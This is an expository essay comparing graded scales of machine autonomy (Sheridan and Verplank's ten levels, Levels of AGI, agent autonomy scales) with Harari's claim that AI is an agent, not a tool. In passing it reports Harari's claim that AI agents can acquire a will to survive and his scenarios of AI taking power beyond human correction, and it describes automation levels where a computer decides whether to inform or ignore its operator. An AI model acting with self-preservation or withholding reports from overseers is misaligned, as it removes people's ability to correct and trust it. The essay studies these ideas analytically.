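# Graded scales of machine autonomy and the claim that AI is an agent, not a tool

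## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that AI "isn't a tool—it is an agent", because unlike earlier technologies it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. At least one scale seems to contradict him by treating tool and agent as different levels of autonomy. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a position paper on how to track progress towards AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities, sets out six levels, from no AI at level 0 to fully autonomous AI at level 5. It calls level 1 "AI as a Tool" and level 5 "AI as an Agent", with consultant, collaborator and expert in between. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank graded the ways a person and a computer can share control of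 an undersea robot.

Whether the ladder and the claim really conflict depends on a handful of words that writers use loosely, "autonomy" and "agency" above all.

### Automation, autonomy and capability

Automation means a machine doing a function that a person did or could do. Harari's example of an older technology, Gutenberg's printing press, is automation in this sense, since it copied Bibles that scribes would otherwise have copied by hand. The term doesn't specify how closely a person had to supervise the press. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how much independence people give it.

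Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the system is. One of their examples is a program that can only call a calculator but is highly autonomous, because it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. Another is a system that scores well on standard tests but has low autonomy, because its developers made it consult its user before each action.

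Commercial practice bears them out to some degree. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40% of sessions. The product is the same for both groups and the autonomy differs. (The experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so a person who approves less may still be watching.)

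ExxonMobil has turned the distinction between capability and permission into a procedure. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. They compare this to how firms treat staff, who may be able to do a job alone but still need approval first. A system's permission rating cannot exceed its capability rating, and where it falls within that limit depends on considerations such as risk, accountability and whether an action can be undone. In their view, a coding program's commits to a source-control repository can be undone, but a program's commands to an industrial chemical process cannot. Two equally capable systems could therefore receive different permission ratings.

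This partly weakens the contradiction described at the start. *Levels of AGI* uses its six levels to describe ways of using a system, and it states explicitly that designers need not choose the highest level a model could manage. The same language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) might serve as a tool for one customer and as something closer to an agent for another. Harari's claim is about what AI is, so a scale that ranks arrangements between people and machines can be sound without contradicting it.

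### Agency, and "AI agent" as a product term

Agency is the capacity to act on goals or intentions, and theories differ on what it requires. The most permissive definition comes from computer science, where an agent is traditionally anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a thermostat would qualify. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, starts by defining agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, then distinguishes kinds and levels of it. Feng and colleagues require the capacity to form and carry out an intention, but they stretch "intention" to mean any impetus for action so that the definition covers software.

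*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives one of the more demanding definitions of agency. Its conditions include an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. According to the paper, no current AI system meets these conditions, and a thermostat clearly does not either.

Much of the dispute over whether AI is an agent is about which of these definitions to adopt, and no experiment will settle that part. Some of it is factual, however. The same paper holds that digital systems, even those that behave in surprising ways, entirely lack intention and internal representation. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes deep learning systems as learning complex representations that support goal-directed behaviour. Researchers can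 look inside these systems for evidence for either side. Evidence about a "moment of conscious decision" would be much harder to find.

Developers use "AI agent" in a narrower sense, to mean an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. These tools are pieces of software that the system can call on, so the word has a different meaning here than in "AI is a tool". Anthropic adopted a similar working definition for its study, while conceding that no agreed one exists. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that the leading companies still disagree. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while the one the paper takes from Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

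*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses an even stricter definition. Its glossary says an AI agent makes plans, adapts through tasks with several steps, and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight", which makes high autonomy part of the definition. A system that stops for approval before every step would not qualify, though the same software could qualify once someone switched the approvals off. The definition by tools avoids this problem and leaves autonomy to be measured separately, so it is more useful for comparing scales. But under that definition, the label is not evidence in the larger dispute. A company may sell an "AI agent" that is not an agent in Harari's sense, and Harari could be right about systems that nobody markets as AI agents.

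### What kind of ruler a scale of autonomy is

Scales of autonomy are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, like finishing places in a race. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses the term for the newer scales for AI agents and gives as an example the researcher Mirsky's six-level scale, L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

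The systems tested in that study sent email, executed shell commands and managed files on their own, but the paper still places them at L2 because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond their abilities. Moving from L2 to L3 therefore requires a system to gain an ability it lacked. The scale provides no way to tell whether this step is bigger than the one from L1 to L2.

### The argument from the continuum

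With these terms in place, the case that the graded scales seem to make against Harari looks like this:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees.
2. Older machines and AI systems lie on the same scale of autonomy.
3. Therefore no categorical break separates AI from earlier technology.

Both premises have respectable support. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that many researchers who have tried to define an agent treat agency as a matter of degree. The paper does the same, counting a system as more agentic the more complex its environment is and the less its user supervises it. Zheng and colleagues' capability scale supports the second premise, since it runs without a gap from pattern-recognition models and isolated manufacturing systems at the lowest level to unmanned manufacturing at the highest.

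The argument has two weaknesses. First, it shifts from autonomy to agency without explanation. The scales measure how far a system runs without people, while Harari is talking about deciding and inventing, so the argument applies to his claim only if these are the same or occur together. The calculator program suggests that one can occur without the other. Second, the argument relies on an unstated assumption that things on one scale can differ only in degree (having more or less of the same property) and never in kind (having a property that the other lacks altogether).

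Five positions recur in the literature:

- AI is an agent, the first technology to make decisions by itself.
- AI is a tool, however elaborate, because agency requires things that machines lack.
- Autonomy comes in degrees, and both older machines and AI have places on the scale.
- Agency has several dimensions, on which a system can score high and low at once.
- Agency is a social judgement that people make about something, and no property of the thing itself.

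People who make graded scales accept premises 1 and 2 but don't have to accept the rest of the argument. They can rank driving systems or software agents for practical purposes without having an opinion on whether systems at the highest level are a new kind of thing.

Harari attacks premise 2. He writes that the printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it or compose a new holy book. If that is the relevant test, the press has no place on the scale of deciding and creating, not even at the bottom. But the press is an easy example for his argument. The thermostat is a harder one, because it responds to its surroundings unsupervised.

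It is harder to say which part of the argument the tool position disputes. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies to Harari directly. On her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, and machines at present cannot do these things. If "autonomy" in premise 1 means agency, she rejects the premise for machines, since something they lack entirely does not come in degrees. If it means unsupervised operation, she has no reason to object to the premise, and she could welcome the conclusion as well, because she already groups AI with earlier technologies and sees the important difference as the one between people and machines.

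Crook disputes the word "same" in premise 2. He distinguishes eight properties relevant to agency, including autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons) and embodiment, and rates a system on each without adding up the results. He rates a video recommender like YouTube's high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy and very low on reflexivity and embodiment. A bacterium, a human being and an industrial robot each have a different profile, so the four cannot be placed on a single scale. Crook acknowledges that the ratings are rough estimates. Although the properties all come in degrees, he concludes that modern AI is neither a traditional tool nor a full agent, and that its profile is qualitatively new. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise grades AI systems on four dimensions and draws separate profiles for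 the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two chatbot-type systems and Waymo's driverless cars.

A more radical objection to premise 1 comes from sociology and anthropology. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is not a quantity that an individual system possesses, so talk of AI's "increasing agency" makes no sense. In their view, agency exists only in whether people treat something as an agent, and they cite a study in which some users of a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. The objection is much stronger against scales of agency than against scales of autonomy. Timaite and Castelle allow that levels of autonomy are arguably relational already, because they track how much control a person keeps, but they object to the idea that a system could attain "full autonomy".

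*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a related argument from within AI research. It argues that whether a system has agency depends on prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which causes to consider, and what should count as pursuing a goal or adapting. Two observers who made the same choices should reach the same verdict, whatever their society thinks of the system.

One can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) agrees that philosophy's traditional all-or-nothing definitions are inadequate for judging current AI, but argues that showing some agent-like qualities is categorically different from having agency. On its account, an agent is a system that things can be up to. Whether a cat pushes a glass off the table can be up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair is not up to it in the same way. A machine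 might therefore gain one agent-like quality after another before anything was up to it.

### What depends on the answer

Timaite and Castelle suspect that companies benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because responsibility for harm can then shift from the developer to the software. Margaryan believes that the way people talk about AI affects how they design and regulate it. Both are reasons to be careful with the word "agent", even if it turns out to be accurate.

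The larger question is how much the history of earlier technologies can show about AI. Harari describes his opponents as saying that every technology has risks and that people use cars despite accidents. He answers that learner drivers learn to brake before they learn to accelerate, and that with AI the order is reversed. This reply does not depend on AI being an agent, since tools need brakes too. His stronger point is that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everyone could picture, while AI produces hundreds of threatening scenarios, many of them hard to imagine. Earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI if it is a new kind of thing, but they are at least relevant if it belongs on a scale with older machines. Even then, an ordinal scale only ranks the levels, so long experience with machines at lower levels does not show how far away the next level is or whether systems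 there will fail in familiar ways.

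## Two binary answers: AI as agent and AI as tool

Harari has made his claim in interviews and lectures since 2023, at first without using the word "agent". Tracing how his wording changed helps to separate his observations about AI from the category he puts it in.

### From "first tool" to "not a tool"

In April 2023, Harari's Economist essay *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* described "new AI tools" that could generate words, images and sounds. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, he asks readers to picture an American election with AI tools that "can be made to" mass-produce political content and scriptures for new cults, so the tools he describes still need someone to direct them.

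Later that year he put more emphasis on what AI itself can do. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, he calls AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and the first that can create new ideas. He repeated the sentence about decisions at a London festival that September, according to Taylor (2023) in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, a report for Fortune. He still called AI a tool in both statements.

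Harari changed his wording in 2024, around the publication of his book *Nexus*. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema, he says that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent". He explains that if you invent a printing press, you decide what to print, and if you invent an atom bomb, you decide which cities to bomb. A tool in this sense leaves such decisions to its owner. He kept his earlier formula but tended to replace "tool" with "technology", as in F&D's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

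He gave the best-known version at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI an agent and "not just another tool". He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but AI is a knife that can decide by itself and can also invent new kinds of knives.

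Harari's observation that AI makes decisions changed little over these three years, but his use of "tool" narrowed. Someone could accept the 2023 sentence and still call AI a tool. To accept the 2024 sentence, they must also agree that nothing that makes decisions can be a tool. Harari supports this claim with examples of earlier inventions, but it is in effect a definition. Evidence about what AI systems do can support his observation without showing that his definition is right.

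### Why decisions would carry power with them

"AI is the first technology in history that can take power away from us," Harari says in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview from March 2024. He had earlier told Fridman that previous tools empowered people because the tools couldn't make decisions, so whoever used a tool gained whatever it could do. Because AI can make decisions, he argued, part of the gain may go to the AI. He said AI systems were already making decisions about loans, mortgages and jobs.

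This relies on a premise that he mostly leaves unstated, namely that power belongs to whoever makes the decisions. History offers it some support. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, he says in Noema, but powerful subordinates overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of them, and a dictator who relies on AI is bringing such a subordinate into the palace. At Davos he told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. (Harari grants that the story is part myth.)

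Generals and mercenaries had ambitions of their own before anyone hired them, and Harari knows that his comparison requires something similar of AI. He told the Davos audience that AI agents had shown in the last four years that they can acquire a will to survive, but he did not describe the evidence. In the same talk he said that AIs are obviously not persons and have neither a body nor a mind. An entity without a mind might still behave like a disloyal subordinate, but the story of Vortigern does not show how.

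Harari has a second argument for the same conclusion, which does not depend on AI rebelling. Many countries treat corporations as legal persons that can own property and sue. New Zealand has given this status to rivers, and India to certain gods. Until now, this has been a convenient fiction, since human executives or trustees made the decisions. Harari expects that AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company without a human making the decisions. If governments then recognise AIs as legal persons, an AI would hold power by ordinary legal means.

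People can often take back a decision they have handed over. A bank that lets a credit officer decide on loans remains more powerful than the officer because it can overrule or dismiss her. Harari's argument therefore depends on decisions that people cannot take back, or no longer think of taking back. His best example is finance, where he imagines AI systems building instruments so complex that no human understands them. People would then be like horses, who can see their owners exchange them for gold coins but don't know what money is. At Davos he suggested this could happen within ten years. If it did, people would be unable to correct the system even if they had every legal right to do so.

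### Bombs and drones

Harari's favourite contrast is between two kinds of weapon. He told the London audience that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima, since atom bombs could not make decisions. In the interview with Fridman, he contrasted this with autonomous weapon systems, which can decide for themselves whom to kill.

The contrast runs two decisions together. One is whether to go to war, or to attack a given city, and the other is which particular person or vehicle to hit. An atom bomb makes neither decision. An autonomous drone may make the second, but commanders still choose to launch it, send it to an area and set the kinds of target it may attack. Harari sometimes describes AI as making the larger decision too. He said that it "starts to decide" which cities to bomb in the Noema interview, and that it can decide for itself what to bomb in a Tokyo talk that Keio University's *Special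 Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) summarises. The drone supports only a narrower claim, that machines can now make some of the decisions in a war. Even that would be a grave change for the people in the drone's path, and his argument is easier to defend in this form. (Whether some older weapons already chose their victims is a separate factual question.)

### What Harari counts as deciding

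Harari explained his test most fully on the athlete Rich Roll's podcast (The Singju Post, *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think*, 2024). He complained that companies now call everything AI, including coffee machines and shoes. On his account, a machine that makes coffee automatically, as programmed in advance, is not AI. It becomes AI if it has watched its owner for weeks, predicts that he would like an espresso and makes one before he presses a button. It is "really" AI if it then offers him a drink it has invented.

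This account includes learning, deciding and inventing in the meaning of "AI", so it is true by definition that AI can decide by itself. It is still unclear which real products meet that definition. Learning may be the hardest requirement for a chatbot, because developers usually train the underlying model and then leave it fixed between releases. The chatbot can adapt within a conversation or use stored notes about a customer, but that is less than learning and changing by itself in the sense Harari seems to intend.

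The test does not require consciousness. He told Fridman that intelligence is the ability to solve problems and attain goals, that consciousness is the ability to feel things such as pain and love, and that as far as anyone knows computers have a great deal of intelligence and no consciousness. Nor does a system have to choose its own goals. In his main example of AI agency, social media companies gave their algorithms the goal of keeping people on the platform for longer. The algorithms, he says, experimented on billions of users and found that material which provokes hatred, greed or fear does this best. He attributes some of the hostility behind the 2016–2018 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar to Facebook's recommendations, at a time when nobody at the company's headquarters spoke Burmese. He adds that hatred of the Rohingya was much older and that his account does not absolve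 the people involved.

In Morning Calm's *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), a conversation for Korean Air's magazine, the evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang questioned whether AI is autonomous, since people can reject its recommendations and it finds the best means to goals it has not set. Harari replied that recommendations are themselves powerful, and gave the example of drivers in Seoul, who once learned the routes and now follow an app with little thought. This answers the point about power but not the one about goals. Harari could have said that a goal such as "increase engagement" leaves so much open that choosing the means is a serious decision in its own right. The feed algorithms support that reply much better than the navigation app does, because no one at the companies had asked them to promote hatred.

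### The case for calling AI a tool

Fox News' *Colbert says he is 'ready' for AI* reports that when Harari put his view to the talk-show host Stephen Colbert, Colbert protested that AIs are "just extensions of us" and that people made them. Harari answered that they are now potentially independent even though people made them. Colbert's objection is too quick, since people also make laws and corporations that they sometimes lose control of. Scholars have offered several better defences of the tool view.

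Margaryan ties her answer to a definition of agency with four conditions: forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. The psychologist Albert Bandura lists the same four, under nearly the same names, in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (2006). For Bandura, intentionality means forming intentions that include a plan for carrying them out. Forethought means setting goals and letting expected results guide present conduct. Self-reactiveness is the ability to motivate oneself and regulate one's conduct, and self-reflectiveness is the ability to examine whether one's thoughts and actions are sound and what they are for.

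Bandura was describing human beings, and he considered the capacity for self-reflection the most distinctly human of the four conditions. As a general test for agency, his list is therefore very strict, and it excludes newborn babies and probably most animals. A wolf that stalks a deer plausibly has intentions and some forethought, but few people would say it examines the meaning of its pursuits. Yet nobody concludes from this that the wolf is a tool. So even if AI fails all four conditions, that alone does not show that it is a tool.

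The conditions can also be read in two ways, as describing how a system functions or what a person experiences in forming and pursuing an intention. On the first reading, a programming assistant that drafts a plan, runs its code, notices an error and revises the plan shows something like forethought and self-reactiveness. On the second, its behaviour is little evidence of either. Margaryan asserts in one sentence that machines "currently" lack all four features, without saying which reading she means or what evidence would count. The word "currently" makes her verdict provisional, which fits poorly with the unqualified claim in her title.

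Margaryan's stronger point is that treating AI as an agent hides who holds the power. She groups Harari's statement with a view of AI as a competitor to human beings, and she follows the philosopher Thomas Fuchs in holding that the agency this view takes from individuals passes to the people who design and control the machines. On that reading, the company in the Myanmar case chose a measure of success, let software rank the posts and did not hire enough people to watch the results. Harari would describe the same facts by saying that the algorithm chose to promote hatred, while Margaryan could say that Facebook chose to let an optimising program run. Her description has the practical advantage of identifying someone who can change the program or answer for it in court.

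She warns that even tools can do harm, because people may become dependent on AI systems and on the logic built into them, which would reduce their autonomy and privacy. Harari's example of the drivers in Seoul would illustrate this just as well.

The philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, whom Margaryan cites in support, hold that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help human beings flourish, not as proxies for human agency. This is advice about what to build, and someone who thinks AI can become an agent has even more reason to follow it, so Harari could endorse it without giving up his claim.

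In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species, and they hardly need a theory of agency to make their claim. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, and argue that people can let capability grow while limiting that power. People can keep control without approving every action, for example through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to have commercial reasons to avoid systems they cannot control, and they think AI will spread through the economy over decades,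 which leaves time to learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor also co-wrote *AI Agents That Matter*, which treats agency as a matter of degree, so one can evidently grade AI systems as more or less agentic and still call all of them tools. By a tool they mean something people can keep under control, and their real disagreement with Harari is over whether people will keep control of AI once it makes a large share of decisions. Both sides appeal to industrial history. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how slowly manufacturers learned to use electricity. Harari told Fridman that societies learned to live with industry only after what he calls failed experiments, including European imperialism and Nazism, and that a similar learning period with AI could cost hundreds of millions of lives. He is warning that people will mishandle AI as they have other powerful technologies, so his warning would stand even if AI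 were a tool.

### The robot painter

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, an essay in the philosophy of art, Holtgrave grants that one can describe AI as an agent of some kind, but asks what the description adds when a human agent is already involved. If someone burns his hair with a toaster because he doesn't know how to use it, the toaster's agency is a poor explanation of the burnt hair.

Holtgrave's main example is a painter who buys a robot that paints. At first the robot often fails to produce what she intends, or produces something unexpected. With practice she learns how to phrase commands, which results to expect and how to get what she wants. Visitors who see the robot at work believe that it made the picture. The painter regards the robot as she regards a brush, and she considers any mistake in the picture her own. Holtgrave thinks the visitors would agree with her if they had her practical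 knowledge. He concludes that the weaker of two apparent agents may count as an agent only because observers do not know how to use it.

He anticipates the objection that nobody understands how modern AI systems work internally. He replies that a photographer can know what a camera will do without knowing its physics, and that researchers are making progress in explaining AI models. He also argues that it doesn't matter if the same request can produce different results each time, because someone who throws dice intends chance to decide the outcome, and no one credits the dice with agency.

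The argument works well for a person who asks a chatbot for song lyrics and keeps adjusting the request. It is less convincing about animals. An experienced shepherd knows her sheepdog at least as well as the painter knows the robot, and she can get almost exactly the movement she wants from it. Most people would still say that the dog acts when it turns the flock. If so, the operator's practical knowledge does not stop the weaker agent from being an agent, and something other than the observer's ignorance must explain why the robot and the dog seem different. The argument also assumes a skilled operator close to the result. In the Myanmar case, no one at headquarters could read the posts that the software was promoting, so no one there could have recognised the result as their own work, as the painter might.

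### The older debate over "tool AI"

People who worry about very capable AI were arguing about tools and agents more than ten years before Harari used the words, and they gave them a more technical meaning. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a post criticising a research institute that studied the risks of such systems. He complained, among other things, that the institute had neglected a safer design, the tool. In his terms, an agent works out which action would best achieve an objective and then carries out that action. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, with an explanation and perhaps some alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could and leaves him free to ignore them. He argued that programmers can build the tool version wherever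 they can separate the calculation from the execution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the following month that this is less simple than it sounds. One of his objections was that people can check driving directions because they understand roads, but they may be unable to foresee the consequences of a plan for a problem beyond human ability. Showing them the plan before it is carried out would then protect them less.

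The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He did not dispute that tools are possible. He argued that tools would lose out to agents, for two reasons. The economic reason is that a person who has to read and approve each recommendation slows the system down, so a business that lets its system act will often beat one that does not. The other reason concerns learning. A system that can take actions, including choosing which data to look at, which calculations to spend time on and how to alter its own design, will tend to become more capable than one that only draws conclusions from what people give it. (The "want" in his title refers to these pressures, which act on designers and customers.)

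Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users switched to automatic approval more often than newcomers, which fits Branwen's first reason. But the figures come from one product, and the experienced users also interrupted it more often, so this is weak evidence that people are giving up control. The example shows how a program can change from a tool to an agent, as Karnofsky distinguishes them, when a user changes a setting.

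In 2012 Karnofsky used a route planner as an example of a harmless tool, and in 2025 Harari used a navigation app to show how much power AI recommendations have gained. Such an app calculates and displays a route while the driver steers, so it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. This is compatible with Harari's question, which is whether a driver who follows the app without thinking still decides anything.

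### One form of argument and several tests

Harari and Margaryan each define an agent, check whether AI fits the definition, and classify it as either an agent or a tool. Both assume that anything that is not an agent is a tool. The wolf is a reason to doubt this, since it would not be a tool even if it did not count as an agent. Holtgrave remarks that present-day AI fits neither the ordinary idea of an agent nor that of a tool, although he goes on to defend the tool view.

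Because the form is the same, the verdict depends largely on which test is used. Suppose a lender uses a program that learned from past loans to score new applicants, and a clerk looks at each score before the lender pays out. The verdicts below follow from the tests, but nobody named in the table discusses this exact case.

| Whose test | What the test asks | Verdict on the loan program | What would change the verdict |
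|---|---|---|---|
| Harari | Does it learn, decide and invent by itself? | Agent, at least in part, if the clerk simply follows the score | The lender replaces it with a fixed formula |
| Margaryan | Does it have forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity? | Tool | The program comes to form intentions and reflect on its conduct |
| Karnofsky | Does it carry out the action it has picked? | Tool | The lender removes the clerk and lets the program pay out |
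| Holtgrave | Does anyone need its agency to explain the result? | Tool, for staff who know what to expect from it | Staff prove unable to gain that knowledge |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Can people keep control of it? | Tool | The lender can no longer audit or withdraw it |

These tests require different kinds of evidence. An inspector could find out in an afternoon whether the clerk ever overrules the program, which is most of what is needed for Harari's test in this case. The lender may not learn whether it can withdraw the program until it tries, by which time other parts of the business depend on the scores. Margaryan's test is the hardest to apply, because the parties would first have to agree on what would count as an intention in a program.

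## The graded view: levels of automation in undersea robots and cockpits

A lender can divide a decision between a clerk and a program in many ways. The clerk might treat the program's score as advice, approve each payment, or have an hour to stop payments that would otherwise go through. Control engineers have ranked such arrangements since 1978, partly to avoid an either/or distinction in their own field.

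That either/or choice was about which jobs belong to people and which to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. He thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. Sheridan reprints the list in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, calls it obviously out of date, and explains that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or it wasn't.

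### An arm on the seabed

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. These machines, called teleoperators, have their own sensors and motors. The intended tasks were searching the seabed, recovering lost objects and handling equipment.

Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could go, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible could go deeper, but its pressure hull and life support made it expensive. Teleoperators needed neither, but their cameras showed little in murky water, and their arms were slower than a human hand and had a poorer sense of touch. Controlling a vehicle without a cable would add a delay, because signals would have to travel as sound, at about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater. An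 operator would wait at least four seconds to see the effect of a command on a vehicle three kilometres down.

Sheridan and his colleagues wrote at the time that nobody had a robot that could do one-off undersea jobs alone, or understood how to build one. Fixed automation could handle jobs that were the same every time, but many were not. They proposed giving the operator modest computer help while leaving the planning and larger decisions to the operator. They also predicted that better computers would take over some of the operator's functions and make the rest more demanding.

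In supervisory control, a machine with sensors, motors and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally steers it directly or reprograms it. Engineers were already describing machines as making their own decisions, within these limits, 45 years before Harari called AI the first tool to make decisions by itself.

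A person and a computer can share control or trade it. When they share control, they work on the same task at the same time, and the computer either makes the operator's work easier or lets the operator do more than they could unaided. When they trade control, the operator hands the whole task to the computer and watches, and can later take it back.

SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks was developing for his thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how trading worked in practice. To program the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the gripper onto the nut, presses a button to record the position, sets the grip force, turns the gripper half a turn and records that position too. She then adds a command to pull back by a set distance and a test of the resistance the arm meets. If the resistance is above a set value, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves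 back, lets go and repeats the turn. If it is below that value, the nut is free and the program ends.

The positions are relative to the arm's starting position, so the same program works on any nut. A second program drops the nut into a box, and the operator can join the two and run them by pressing one button. She can interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. Taking over is awkward, however, because the stick and the arm are usually in different positions by then, and the system has to resolve the mismatch first.

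### The ten levels

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Many readers know the list from a simplified version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which differs from the original in several places.

| Level | 1978 list | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person works out what to do, then hands it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
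| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and recommends one, which the person can disregard | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
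| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in ample time to stop it | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The same |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The same |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know | The same |
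| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Suppose the arm has to lift a lost instrument package that it could grip in several places. At level 2 of the 1978 list, the computer lays out the possible grips. At level 3 it also recommends one, but still shows the operator the others. At level 4 it chooses one grip and shows her only that one, which she can use or refuse. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is small, and an operator in a hurry might not notice it.

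The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more, because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If she isn't paying attention, the package stays on the seabed at level 5, but the arm lifts it at level 6. Under the 1978 wording of level 6 she has plenty of time to object, while under the 2000 wording her time is merely limited, possibly to a few seconds. A designer working from the later list could therefore build a much weaker veto and still claim level 6.

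From level 7 up, the operator cannot object in advance. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards. The arm lifts the package just as independently at all three, but at level 8 it may do so without telling anyone, and at level 9 the computer decides whether she needs to know. At level 10 of the 1978 list, the computer also decides whether to lift the package at all. Harari's knife that decides by itself would belong at this level, which was on the list long before anyone could build such a machine.

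Each level describes how a person and a computer handle one elementary decision, not a whole machine. In the program for removing nuts, the operator decides that the nut should come off and hands the work to the computer, which is level 1 on the 1978 list. After every half turn, the computer decides alone whether the nut is still attached, which is at least level 7. SUPERMAN's level therefore depends on which decision is graded. On the 2000 list, the operator's decision doesn't fit level 1 very well, because at that level the computer gives no help, and here it does all the turning.

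### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues thought the list was mainly about choosing an action, which is only part of what machines do for people. They divided a task into four functions that follow the steps of human thought and action: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

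Automation that acquires information might, at a low level, use a motor to point a radar where the operator wants it and, at a high level, filter out some readings before she sees them. Automation that analyzes information might extend a trend into the future or, at a higher level, combine several measurements into one. The ten-step list grades automation that selects decisions. An example of automation that carries out decisions is a photocopier, which may leave the sorting to its user or sort, collate and staple the pages itself.

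TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, can be analyzed in terms of all four functions. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes it as essentially a backup that monitors traffic in case the controller, and in clear weather also the pilot, misses a conflict.

- Acquiring information: the unit on board queries the transponders (radio devices that reply automatically) of nearby aircraft and obtains their distance and altitude. It does this continuously without a request from the pilots, so the level is high.
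- Analysing it: the unit calculates how soon another aircraft will come closest and whether the vertical gap will be too small. This level is high as well, and the pilots could not do the same calculation in the time available.
- Selecting a decision: if the gap is too small, the unit selects a climb or a descent, usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point. The instrument panel shows a vertical speed to seek and another to avoid, and a voice calls out "climb climb climb". The pilots get one recommendation and can refuse it, which is level 4 on the 2000 list.
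- Carrying it out: the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, so the level is low. Airbus later introduced an autopilot mode that can fly it, which raises this level and leaves the other three as they were.

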